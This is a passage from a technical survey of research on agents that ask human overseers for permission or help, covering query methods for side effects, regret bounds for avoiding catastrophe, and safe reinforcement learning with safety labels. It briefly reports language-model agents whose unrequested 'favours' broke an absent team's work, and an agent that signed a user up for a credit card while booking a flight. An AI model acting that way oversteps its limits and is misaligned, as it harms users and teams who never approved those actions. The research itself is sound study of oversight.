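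The robot never needs to ask about the building's third box or third door. If a plan is acceptable to the overseer, we can lock every unknown feature it doesn't change and find the best plan under those locks. That best plan is a dominating policy, so it is already on the robot's list. It does at least as well as the first plan and changes no unknown feature that the first plan didn't. An answer about door 3 therefore can't give the robot a better plan for this task, although it might for the next one.

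### One interruption to improve a safe plan

In the 2018 paper the robot can interrupt its overseer once, with a question about at most *k* features, and she says of each whether it is free. Let *u*(*Q*, *C*) be the value of the robot's best plan after it asks about the features in *Q*, when those in *C* are really free. It may then change only the unknown features that are in both *Q* and *C*. The *maximum regret* of a question is

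MR(*Q*) = max over *Q*′ and *C* of [*u*(*Q*′, *C*) − *u*(*Q*, *C*)],

where *Q*′ is any other question of the same size. The robot imagines an opponent who picks the overseer's true preferences, and a rival question, to make *Q* look as bad as possible. It then asks the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is called the *minimax-regret query*.

Suppose the carpet route takes 4 minutes, the route past box 1 takes 6, the route past box 2 takes 7, and the walk around the boxes takes 10. A detour that changes none of the features the robot is unsure about takes 20. The robot can ask about two features.

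| Question | Worst case | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| carpet and door 2 | only box 1 and door 2 are free | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| carpet and either box | only box 1 and door 2 are free | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| door 2 and either box | only the carpet is free | 20 − 4 = 16 |
| both boxes | only the carpet is free | 20 − 4 = 16 |

The agent should ask about the carpet and door 2. Asking about both boxes is useless whatever the overseer answers, because every route that moves a box also opens door 2.

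Checking every rival question and every set of preferences would take too long. Zhang and colleagues show that the opponent only needs to consider dominating policies that change at most *k* unknown features and, for each one, to free exactly the features it changes. They also prove that the robot can skip many questions. If an earlier question's largest loss came from a particular plan, a new question that covers none of that plan's features beyond those the earlier question covered will have a largest loss at least as great.

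They tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid with 10 carpets, all unknown, in 1,500 random layouts. The robot received a random penalty of up to 1 for crossing a bare square and none for crossing a carpet, so it generally preferred the carpets. The left column and top row never had carpets, which guaranteed one acceptable route. They compared the method with an exhaustive search over the relevant features, a greedy method called Chain of Adversaries, asking random questions, and asking no question.

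The new method always matched the exhaustive search, as the proofs guarantee, and was much faster for longer questions. Chain of Adversaries often did as well when *k* was small but fell behind as *k* grew, with the widest gap when the robot could ask about 4 of 10 relevant features. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well, so the extra computation is worthwhile mainly when the overseer will tolerate only a few questions out of many.

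Minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is. A robot that uses it will guard against its overseer minding a dirty carpet even if she almost never does. In a version with probabilities, Zhang and colleagues found that their method still beat the greedy one except when the chance of a yes was very low or very high.

Permissions can also be more detailed than free or locked. An overseer may not mind an open door as long as the robot closes it by the end. With this option, the greedy method used both of its questions on door 2, asking whether it was locked and whether the robot had to close it. Permission to leave the door open is worth very little, because closing it takes only one extra step. The minimax-regret method asked about door 2 and the carpet instead.

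### Finding a first safe plan, or proving there is none

The robot in the 2020 paper starts without a policy it knows is safe. It asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or can tell the overseer that none exists. It assigns each feature a probability of being free to change, treats those probabilities as independent, and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

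The robot knows that no safe policy exists once every dominating policy changes a feature it knows is locked. To tell when a safe policy does exist, it uses *irreducible infeasible sets*, an idea from linear programming. If all the features in such a set are locked and every other unknown feature is free, no safe policy exists, but freeing any one feature in the set opens a route. In the 2020 version of the building, the possible routes change the carpet, or box 1 and door 2, or box 2 and door 2. The irreducible infeasible sets are therefore {carpet, door 2} and {carpet, box 1, box 2}. A safe policy exists once every set contains a feature the robot knows is free.

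Both conditions are *set-cover* problems, which require picking items until every set on a list contains at least one of them. The robot has an added difficulty because it can choose which feature to ask about but not the answer.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three relevant features, which can stand for a rug, a crate and a gate. There are two routes, and both cross the rug. One then moves the crate and the other opens the gate. The rug is free with probability 0.5, and the crate and the gate with probability 0.6 each. A natural approach is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. Both routes have a probability of 0.3, so the robot starts with the crate. The alternative is to start with the rug:

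| First question | Answers | Probability | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| rug | rug locked | 0.5 | 1 |
| rug | rug free, crate free | 0.3 | 2 |
| rug | rug free, crate locked, then ask about the gate | 0.2 | 3 |
| crate | crate free, then ask about the rug | 0.6 | 2 |
| crate | crate locked, gate locked | 0.16 | 2 |
| crate | crate locked, gate free, then ask about the rug | 0.24 | 3 |

Starting with the rug takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 questions on average. Starting with the crate takes 0.6 × 2 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.24 × 3 = 2.24. Half the time, one answer about the rug rules out both routes, and the robot can stop asking.

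The example is a little unfair to the likeliest-route approach. Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik (2013), in *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover*, cite a known result for the case where several conditions must all hold and each takes the same effort to check. The best order starts with the condition most likely to fail. If the robot picked the likeliest route but asked first about the feature least likely to be acceptable, it would start with the rug and also average 1.7 questions. The example therefore shows that the robot should ask early about features that are likely to be unacceptable, but it doesn't show that the robot needs roadblocks to do so.

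### Two greedy rules

Working out the best sequence of questions in advance becomes impractical as features accumulate, so Zhang and colleagues have the robot choose one question at a time. Their simpler rule scores each feature by its expected progress on both lists. If the feature is free with probability *p*, its score is

*p* × (share of remaining roadblocks that contain it) + (1 − *p*) × (share of remaining routes that contain it).

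The roadblocks in the example are {rug} and {crate, gate}. The rug scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, while the crate and the gate each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the rug. If the human says yes, the robot removes every roadblock that contains the feature and deletes the feature from the remaining routes. If the human says no, the robot removes every route that contains the feature and deletes the feature from the remaining roadblocks. The robot stops when it has no roadblocks or no routes left.

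This rule can focus on the wrong outcome. Suppose the rug is free with probability 0.9, and the crate and the gate are each free with probability 0.1. The rug still scores higher, 0.55 against 0.5, but the chance that any safe policy exists is only about 17%. The robot would do better to ask about the crate and the gate first, because two questions are then usually enough to determine whether a safe policy exists. Starting with the rug takes 2.71 questions on average, against 2.09 for starting with the crate.

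The more elaborate rule, the *inverse coverage ratio*, avoids this mistake by estimating how many questions remain. It divides the number of remaining roadblocks by the largest number that one question can be expected to remove, then multiplies the result by the probability that a safe policy exists. It does the same for routes, but multiplies by the probability that no safe policy exists, and adds the two results. The robot asks the question that leaves the lowest expected estimate.

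The experiments again used a 6 × 6 grid, but with five random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, and ran 200 trials per setting. The comparison included the exact optimum, the likeliest-route approach, versions of the simple score that used only one of the two lists, and rules that tried to shift the probability of a safe policy as far as possible. Most methods averaged between 1.5 and 3 questions. Both new rules asked nearly as few questions as the optimum, and fewer than the other shortcuts. With 14 carpets, the exact optimum took about 41 seconds to compute each question, while the greedy rules took a fraction of that. The inverse coverage ratio was slightly slower than the simple score but performed slightly better.

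Zhang and colleagues then fixed the number of carpets at 14 and varied the probability that a carpet was free. Looking only at roadblocks worked well when most carpets were likely to be free, and looking only at routes worked well when most were likely to be locked. The two new rules worked well across the whole range. On a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, the robot spent only five seconds listing routes and roadblocks, so its lists could be incomplete. The inverse coverage ratio still came closest to an imaginary robot that knew all the answers and asked only enough questions to prove whether a safe route existed.

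These trials used the version of the likeliest-route approach in which the agent asks about the strongest feature first, so the results don't show how much of the approach's deficit a better question order would have removed.

### A guarantee, and a gap in the list

Zhang and colleagues couldn't prove a general bound on how close their greedy rules come to the optimum, and they left this for future work. A bound for the simple score seems to follow from the earlier paper by Deshpande and colleagues, which studies how to evaluate a yes-or-no formula while limiting the effort spent learning its inputs. Their method applies when the formula is available both as a list of alternatives, any one of which is enough, and as a list of requirements, all of which must hold. Here, the alternatives are the robot's routes, and the requirements are that each roadblock contains a free feature.

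Their algorithm greedily reduces the product of *R*, the number of routes left, and *B*, the number of roadblocks left. If a feature is in *m* roadblocks and *n* routes, a yes reduces the product by *mR* and a no reduces it by *nB*. The expected reduction is *pmR* + (1 − *p*)*nB*, where *p* is the probability of a yes. Dividing this by *BR* gives the robot's simple score, so the two methods always ask the same question. The average number of questions should then be at most ln(*BR*) + 1 times the optimum, where *B* and *R* are now the numbers at the start.

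That bound relies on a general theorem by Golovin and Krause, and *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) reports that their proof had a flaw. According to *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022), the corrected proof gives only a bound with the logarithm squared. For independent answers, Deshpande and colleagues use a separate argument to derive a bound of 2(ln *P* + 1), where *P* is the most that one answer can take off the product. All of these bounds are too loose to be useful in a small case. For the rug, the crate and the gate, the best one allows about four questions, but there are only three to ask.

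The bound also requires a complete list of roadblocks, and the 2020 paper's shortcut for computing them can miss some. The shortcut looks for sets that share exactly one feature with every route. Suppose three routes change {rug, crate}, {crate, gate} and {rug, gate}. Locking the rug and the crate blocks all three routes, and freeing either one opens a route, so {rug, crate} is a roadblock by the paper's definition. But it shares two features with the first route, so the shortcut leaves it out. The shortcut finds no roadblocks in this example, and a robot that treated the empty list as proof of a safe policy would stop asking immediately. The robot still wouldn't change anything without permission, because the linear program would then fail to find a permitted plan. An implementation should list the minimal roadblocks directly.

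### Too many features

In the worst case, the robot solves one linear program for every combination of relevant features, or 2^*n* programs for *n* features. The exact optimum in the 2020 experiments is even harder to compute, because each feature can be free, locked or unknown. With 14 features, there are 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, situations to plan for.

The list of roadblocks can grow just as quickly. If a building has 20 routes and each needs permission for two features of its own, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) roadblocks, because each roadblock takes one feature from every route. Deshpande and colleagues point to a method that still solves this case exactly and efficiently, since no feature appears twice in the formula. The problem is hard when routes share features, like the two that cross the rug. *Evaluation of DNF Formulas* (2013) offers an algorithm that needs only the list of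 routes, but the approximation factor it guarantees is never less than twice the number of routes.

Asking one question at a time also interrupts the overseer repeatedly. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (2018) studies what happens when the questions must come in a few batches. The guarantee on the total number of questions gets weaker as the number of batches falls. Even so, an owner who checks her phone three times a day might prefer ten questions in three batches to seven spread over the afternoon.

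### Answers that resemble each other

Both Michigan papers assume that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about another. An owner who won't let the robot muddy one carpet probably won't let it muddy the next, so a robot that treats the carpets separately asks more questions than it needs to. The 2018 paper suggests grouping features that are certain to have the same answer and asking about only one feature in each group.

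*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tries to predict a user's decisions about data from their earlier decisions and those of other users. Participants in its study were fairly consistent, both within one area of life and across areas. Such predictions would be a good source for the probabilities that the 2020 method assumes the robot already has. Using predictions instead of asking the user is riskier, because the agent will sometimes do what the user would have refused. The Michigan robot avoids this by never changing an unknown feature without permission.

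The robot in Anand and Saisubramanian's *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also generalises from the answers it gets. It groups similar states, asks more questions where its last predictions were most wrong, and learns to predict whether an action's side effects will be absent, mild or severe. After learning that breaking a vase is severe on a hard floor and mild on a carpet, it can apply this in places it never asked about. It also chooses whether to request an approval, a correction or a demonstration, or to track the person's gaze. It bases this choice on how much it would learn, how much effort the person would have to make, and how likely they are to reply.

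In four simulated settings, this robot caused about as much harm as the best rival methods, or less. Its journeys were longer, though, and in a city navigation task its average cost was about 49, against 36 for a robot that ignored side effects. It starts by assuming that every action is harmless, the opposite of the Michigan rule, so where its predictions are wrong, it may break something that the Michigan robot would have left alone. The feedback in these tests was simulated, immediate and accurate, so they don't show how the robot would cope with a distracted owner.

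### Consequences the agent doesn't foresee

The Michigan robot knows what each of its actions will do and lacks only permission. The agent in Plaut and colleagues' Heaven or Hell problem doesn't know what its actions will do, and software agents often don't either. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents built on language models that did favours for one another, which sometimes broke the work of an absent team. Of these favours, 43.9% were harmful. That share fell to 25.5% when an automatic check listed the files edited before an error, and to 20.7% when the check identified the code that caused the error. The agents also granted more favours overall. They seem to have caused much of the harm because they hadn't foreseen it, and asking permission wouldn't have helped with consequences they hadn't thought of.

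An agent that knows about a possible problem may still not ask about it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small language models with examples of actions they must not take. None of the trained versions learned to ask when a task left it unclear which contact the user meant. Telling an agent to ask more often may also have little effect. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), such instructions changed the number of questions by at most 0.3 per episode.

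### Side effects that aren't on any list

The Michigan papers give the robot its list of features and assume that the overseer understands each one. If she doesn't, she may say yes to something she never had in mind. The list may also be incomplete. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) argue that designers can't avoid incomplete models in the open world, and that agents cause undesirable side effects because of what the models leave out. A robot with no feature for the cat can't ask whether the cat may get out, and its rule about unknown features doesn't protect the cat.

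Nobody can list every side effect that a web agent should ask about. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) describes an agent that books a flight and signs the user up for a new credit card to get a better price. The paper proposes that agents report side effects that are surprising or violate social norms, in some cases before acting, so that the user can step in. Designers can use this criterion to choose which side effects to include, but the agent still has to judge what would surprise someone.

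Another option is to discourage large changes in general. One such method penalises any action that greatly alters the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals, whether or not those goals matter to anyone. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method by adjusting the strength of the penalty as the agent works, which gives a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. The agent doesn't need a list of features or an overseer who is free to answer. But the guarantee still allows some violations, and the agent can't learn from a penalty that its owner wants to get rid of the carpet. An agent could use both methods, asking about changes to the features on its list and using the penalty for the rest.

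## Can the agent ask less over time and still avoid disaster?

The robot that asked about carpets and boxes knew what each of its actions would change, so it could ask before it set out. An agent that doesn't know what its actions will do has to decide at every step whether to ask. At first it may need to ask almost constantly, but we hope it can learn from the answers and ask on a smaller and smaller share of steps without causing a disaster. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) proves that this isn't possible in general and identifies some conditions under which it is.

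### Multiplying the chances of survival

In their model, the agent observes an input *x* describing its situation at each step, then either chooses its own action or asks the overseer and copies hers. The payoff μ(*x*, *y*) is the chance that action *y* in situation *x* avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs from all the steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The steps don't have to be independent, because each payoff is already conditional on the agent having survived the earlier ones.

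Most learning theorists add payoffs up instead, and count an agent as successful if its average error per step shrinks towards zero. Suppose the coffee robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreparable accident at each step. Its average payoff is a near-perfect 0.999, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an accident is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To keep the total risk at 1%, its risk per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000 over 1,000 steps, or about 1 in 100 million over a million steps.

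Plaut and colleagues therefore want the agent's total regret, not just its average regret, to approach zero as the number of steps *T* grows. Here *T* is the planned length of the whole run. An agent can't take back a risk it has already taken, but if it expects a longer run, it can apply a stricter standard from the first step and so finish with a smaller total.

The agent never observes the payoffs, so it learns about danger only from the overseer's answers. For example, a robot that reaches past a vase without touching it doesn't learn whether the chance of breaking it was one in ten or one in a million.

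The published version of the paper defines regret as a difference of logarithms:

*R* = log Π μ(*x*, overseer's action) − log Π μ(*x*, agent's action),

where Π multiplies over all the steps. An earlier draft subtracted the two products directly, which is a more forgiving measure. Suppose an overseer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through a very dangerous job and the agent has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The plain difference is less than 0.001, so the agent looks almost perfect even though it is a thousand times less likely to survive. The difference of logarithms is about 6.9. When the regret is 0.01, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 99% of the overseer's.

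Zero has no logarithm, so Plaut and colleagues assume that the overseer's payoff never falls below some positive minimum. If the agent takes an action that is certain to be catastrophic, its regret is infinite. Plaut and colleagues also prove similar results for ordinary regret, which is based on the sum of the payoffs.

### Learning from similar situations

A robot in a real kitchen will probably never see exactly the same situation twice, so it has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that allows this *local generalization*. For any two situations *x* and *x*′,

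|μ(*x*, overseer's action in *x*) − μ(*x*, overseer's action in *x*′)| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′).

The left side is the risk the agent takes if it is in *x* but copies what the overseer did in *x*′. This risk is assumed to be small when the two situations are similar, and *L* limits how quickly it can grow as they become less similar.

The paper's example is a doctor reading X-rays. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If *L* is 0.02 per millimetre, an agent that copies the doctor's decision about the smaller spot adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

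The assumption fails if the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm and the agent's description of the spot records only its size in millimetres. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would place those two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to have that description or know the value of *L*, but it must measure how far its current situation is from the relevant earlier ones. This is still demanding, because a robot that compared camera images pixel by pixel might treat a china vase and a plastic copy as nearly identical. However, they prove that avoiding catastrophe without local generalization is impossible, even under the favourable conditions of their main theorem.

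### Why some environments require endless questions

Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls towards zero, its regret grows without limit in some environments, even if the overseer never causes a catastrophe. In the worst case, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero as the run gets longer.

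The proof uses a dial that shows a random position between 0 and 1 at each step, and an agent that must press one of two buttons. The dial is divided into *f* equal sections, and a coin tossed in advance for each section decides which button is safe there. The wrong button causes a catastrophe with probability *L*/(2*f*) in the middle of a section, and this probability falls to zero at the edges. Because both buttons are harmless at the edges, the safe button can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about neighbouring sections from an answer about one section.

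In a section where it has never asked, the agent can only guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. The average danger of a wrong guess is *L*/(4*f*), so if most sections have had no question, the regret is roughly

(*T*/2) × *L*/(4*f*) = *LT*/(8*f*).

Someone designing the worst environment has to choose the number of sections, *f*, carefully, because more sections leave more of the dial unexplored but make each mistake less dangerous. With *f* = *T*, the regret stays around *L*/8 however long the agent runs. Plaut and colleagues instead set *f* to about √(*QT*), where *Q* is the number of questions. If *Q* grows more slowly than *T*, there are far more sections than questions and far more steps than sections, so the dangerous guesses keep accumulating.

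For example, suppose *L* is 1 and the agent asks 100 questions in a million steps. The designer uses 10,000 sections, and the agent never asks about at least 9,900 of them. Its regret is about 12.4, so it has roughly a 4 in a million chance of avoiding disaster for the whole run. If it asks 10,000 questions, the designer uses 100,000 sections, and the agent has only about a one in three chance.

This result is about the worst environment, and most kitchens are not like the dial. The safe way to hold a jug is unlikely to switch back and forth thousands of times as the robot moves along the counter. The overseer's policy in the proof also has to become more complicated without limit as the run gets longer. An agent can do better if it knows that its overseer follows a simpler rule.

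### When is the overseer's policy simple enough?

For their positive theorem, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the overseer's and that this class is simple in one of two senses.

The first uses the *Littlestone dimension*. Suppose an opponent presents situations one at a time. For each one, the agent predicts what the overseer would do and then sees the correct answer. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that the opponent can force even the best predictor to make. If it is 7, the best predictor makes at most seven mistakes, however long the sequence of situations is.

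Some simple rules fail this test. Suppose the owner wants the robot to lift a jug only if it is at least a certain distance from the edge of the counter, and the robot doesn't know the distance. The opponent can place the next jug halfway between the closest jug that was fine to lift and the farthest one that wasn't, then declare the robot's prediction wrong. The gap halves each time but never reaches zero, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

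The class of jug rules does have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations for which the class includes a policy for every possible combination of answers. For one jug, some rule in the class lifts it and another leaves it. For two jugs, no rule lifts the one nearer the edge and leaves the other, so the VC dimension is 1.

With a finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires *smooth* inputs, which means the opponent chooses only the probabilities of different situations and can't concentrate them too heavily. If the smoothness parameter σ is 0.1, the next jug has at most a 10% chance of being in a range that covers 1% of the counter, so the opponent can't keep aiming at an ever-smaller gap.

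Under either of these conditions, together with local generalization, there is an algorithm whose regret and share of steps spent asking questions both approach zero as *T* grows. The same conditions on the policy class make ordinary online learning possible, where no mistake is catastrophic. Such a class therefore remains learnable when mistakes can be catastrophic, provided that the agent has someone to ask and can generalize between similar situations. It is still unknown whether a finite VC dimension is enough when the inputs aren't smooth, although Plaut and colleagues show that it is for some classes.

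### The algorithm, step by step

The agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies that closely approximates the whole class, and gives them equal weight. It then works as follows:

1. On a small random share of steps, ask the overseer regardless of the situation. Lower the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently from her.
2. On the other steps, pick a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and see which action it proposes.
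3. Search the stored answers for the most similar situation in which the overseer took that same action.
4. If there is no similar enough situation, ask the overseer, take her action and store the answer.
5. Otherwise, take the proposed action without asking.

The random questions and the weights come from a standard method called Hedge, which limits how often the agent's choice differs from the overseer's. The similarity check limits the risk each such mistake adds, because it lets the agent act alone only when the overseer took the same action in a similar situation. By local generalization, a mistake then adds at most *L* times the similarity threshold to the risk, so the total added risk is at most that amount times the number of mistakes.

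The agent needs to search for the same action as well as a similar situation. If the robot proposes to lift a jug, it should not treat the fact that its owner left a nearly identical jug alone as evidence that lifting is safe.

Suppose one number between 0 and 1 describes the agent's situation and the agent runs for a million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the recommended settings use a similarity threshold of 0.0001 and have the agent ask a random question on one step in ten. The agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most about 0.0001 to the risk, so its total regret is about 0.01. The overseer answers about 100,000 random questions and up to about 10,000 more about unfamiliar situations.

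The agent asks a limited number of questions about unfamiliar situations. Most pairs of situations it stores must be far apart, which leaves room for only so many. The exception is when the overseer's action differs from the proposed one, because the agent may then store a situation right beside an old one. Each such case is a wrong prediction by a candidate policy, and Hedge limits how many of those there are.

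The length of the candidate list is a bigger practical problem. For a class with VC dimension *d*, the proof allows up to (41/ε)^*d* candidates, where ε measures how closely they approximate the class. With *d* = 5 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is about 10²⁸ policies, and the running time of each step is proportional to the list's length. Plaut and colleagues hope to adapt faster methods from ordinary online learning, but for now the algorithm is mainly a proof that such an agent can exist.

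### When actions affect what happens next

In the model so far, regret compares the agent and the overseer on the same sequence of situations, but in a Markov decision process their actions can lead to different situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe* ends by asking whether an agent can make both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than *T* when some actions are irreversible and nobody resets it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* answers yes, under similar conditions.

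The agent now has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, so a robot that stands still all day no longer counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues measure regret by comparing the total rewards the overseer and the agent would earn if each acted separately from the same starting state. If the robot floods the kitchen on its first morning, its regret includes the reward for all the coffee its owner would have made afterward.

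The proof uses three reductions, each of which uses a solution to one problem to solve a harder one. It starts with an ordinary learner that is told the correct action after every step. In the first reduction, the learner is told the correct action only on *k* randomly chosen steps out of *T*, and learns from those alone. Its mistakes on those steps are a fair sample of its mistakes overall. If it makes 5 mistakes on the 1% of steps where it gets feedback, it will make about 500 in total, so the bound on its mistakes increases by a factor of *T*/*k*.

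The second reduction adds the similarity check, so the agent follows the learner in familiar situations and asks the overseer in unfamiliar ones. This limits the chance of catastrophe for the same reason as before. *Avoiding Catastrophe* proved this only for Hedge, but the reduction works with any learner that makes few enough mistakes.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues split the agent's lost reward into two parts, one from reaching worse states than the overseer would have reached, and one from choosing worse actions than she would choose in the states the agent does reach. To bound the first part, they choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving between states. They can choose these payoffs after the fact because the agent's behaviour can't depend on payoffs it never sees. If *R* is the bound on the agent's regret for avoiding catastrophe,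 its lost reward over the whole run is at most (*T* + 1) × *R*.

This also explains why the total regret for catastrophe must approach zero. If *R* stayed constant, the bound on lost reward would grow in proportion to *T*, as it does for an agent that falls into a trap at the start.

Earlier guarantees of this kind, from Kosoy and from Maillard and colleagues, assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. Their regret bounds also grow in proportion to the number of states. Kosoy's agent, however, can eventually do better than its advisor, as long as the advisor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

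### How many questions is that?

The bounds on lost reward and on the number of questions both grow as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is always below 1, so the share of steps with a question does approach zero. How quickly it does so depends heavily on *n*. Ignoring constants and logarithms gives these figures:

| Dimensions | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps | Run length needed for a 10% share |
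|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% | 10²² |

The agent asks on about one step in thirty with one dimension, but on more than half with ten. Getting that share down to 10% would take far longer than the age of the universe at one step per second. The bound on lost reward has the same exponent, so in ten dimensions it allows the agent to lose 534,000 out of a possible million, which is a very weak guarantee. Describing a kitchen would also take many more than ten numbers.

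The figures rise steeply because the agent may need an answer near every point in the space of situations. Covering a line at intervals of a tenth takes about 10 points, while covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes about 10 billion. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for agents that can recover from any error, has the same exponent. This suggests that asking for help doesn't cause the steep rise.

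These are worst-case upper bounds, so an agent in an ordinary environment may ask much less. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of examples collected in advance would improve the bounds considerably, because the agent wouldn't have to cover the whole space with questions. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### Asking for safety labels between attempts

Both of these agents ask "What would you do here?" and need an immediate answer. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022), the agent instead asks "Is this action safe in this state?" and can wait until the end of an attempt to ask. The paper's example is a robot learning to vacuum a house without falling down the stairs, running over electrical cords or sucking up the owner's possessions. Between attempts, the owner labels actions as safe or unsafe in states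 the robot has visited. The robot must never take an unsafe action, even while learning.

Yes-or-no labels give less information than scores. Suppose the owner says it is safe for the robot to drive forward when it is 20 cm from the stairs and unsafe when it is 5 cm away. The robot still knows nothing about the distances in between. If she had scored those two distances +10 and −5, and the robot knew that the score changes linearly with distance, it could calculate that the limit is 10 cm. Bennett and colleagues use labels anyway because people find them easier to give.

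Their algorithm, SABRE, keeps every safety rule from a known class that agrees with all the labels so far. A state is in the *region of disagreement* if the remaining rules disagree about whether some action there is safe. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find the policies that are safe according to every remaining rule, and use only those for now.
2. Give the robot a reward for reaching the region of disagreement, and train it to collect that reward using the permitted policies.
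3. Run the trained policy for several attempts, and ask the owner to label the doubtful actions in the states it reached.
4. Discard the rules that her labels contradict, and repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Update the set of permitted policies and start again. After enough rounds, train the robot on its real task using only policies that are now known to be safe.

The robot seeks out situations it is unsure about, but takes only actions it knows to be safe while there. It might drive near the stairs, stop, and ask afterwards whether it could have gone closer. A simpler method would train the robot on its real task, switch to a safe policy whenever it was unsure, and ask about the states where that happened. Bennett and colleagues object that this method doesn't seek out uncertain states, so it is hard to guarantee how quickly the uncertainty will shrink or how many labels the owner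 will have to give.

The robot can leave some doubts unresolved. If an attempt has *H* steps and every safe policy has at most a probability *U* of reaching a doubtful state, restricting the robot to known safe policies reduces its reward by at most *H* × *U*. With 100 steps and a 1 in 1,000 chance, it loses at most 0.1 out of a possible 100.

Under their assumptions, Bennett and colleagues prove that the robot never takes an unsafe action during training, and that its final policy is safe and very likely to be close to the best safe policy. The number of labels grows more slowly than the number of attempts.

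SABRE can guarantee complete safety because it starts with more knowledge than Plaut's agents do. Bennett and colleagues assume that the robot already has one policy known to be safe, such as not moving, and that the true safety rule is in a known class of rules. If that class contained only rules about distance from the stairs, labels from dry days could lead the robot to treat 15 cm as always safe, and it would then slip on a wet floor. They also assume a reinforcement learning method that can nearly maximise any reward while using only permitted policies. The robot also starts a new attempt after each one ends, which Plaut's agents can't count on.

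A yes-or-no label also doesn't record the size of a risk. An owner who would accept a small chance of a scratched skirting board has to decide for herself whether to label an action with that risk as safe.

### Learning when there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) is about an agent without an overseer. At each step, the agent either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and the reward for committing changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent learns from the rewards it gets when it commits, so it can learn from a minor accident before it has a serious one.

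Such an agent provably needs to be cautious. Suppose very unfamiliar situations are rare but so extreme that the average distance from familiar ones is infinite, and the harm from committing grows with that distance. Then any agent that always commits on its first step has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms would fail at the first step because they begin by trying every option once.

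Caution doesn't help if every situation is very unfamiliar. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps, and every situation is 1,000 units from anything it knows. In one possible world, committing earns 1 each time, so an agent that never commits misses out on 1,000. In another, committing loses 999 each time. As with Heaven and Hell, the agent can't tell which world it is in without committing, so if both are equally likely, its expected regret is about 500 at best.

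Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets a trusted region around familiar situations, and the region is larger for longer runs. The agent always abstains outside it and commits inside it unless its evidence already shows that committing is harmful. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per step approaches zero. The regret bound gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions grows, so Liaw and Plaut consider it most meaningful in low dimensions.

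This guarantee is weaker than the one for avoiding catastrophe with an overseer's help, because total regret can keep growing. It also requires that the agent can always abstain safely. A vacuum robot usually can, but the ship that had to choose between a missing sailor and its fuel supply couldn't abstain safely.

### What the guarantees leave out

Plaut's agents with an overseer never stop asking altogether, though the share of steps on which they ask falls, so someone has to be available for the whole run. In the one-dimensional example, an agent asks about 32,000 questions in a run of a million steps and about 53,000 in a run of two million.

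The theorems also bound the number of questions and the regret separately, because Plaut and colleagues find it unclear how to trade one off against the other. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, study a classification problem in which the agent incurs a penalty for calling an expert, but if it guesses instead, it doesn't find out whether it was right. This is closer to the earlier calculation of when an answer is worth the overseer's time, but a designer still has to decide how much weight to give that time compared with a mistake.

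The theorems assume that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, but reliably recognising unfamiliar inputs is still an unsolved problem in machine learning. If the agent mistakes a new danger for something familiar, the theorems' guarantees no longer hold. Experiments, such as those with the video game CoinRun, can test whether trained agents notice when a situation is unfamiliar.

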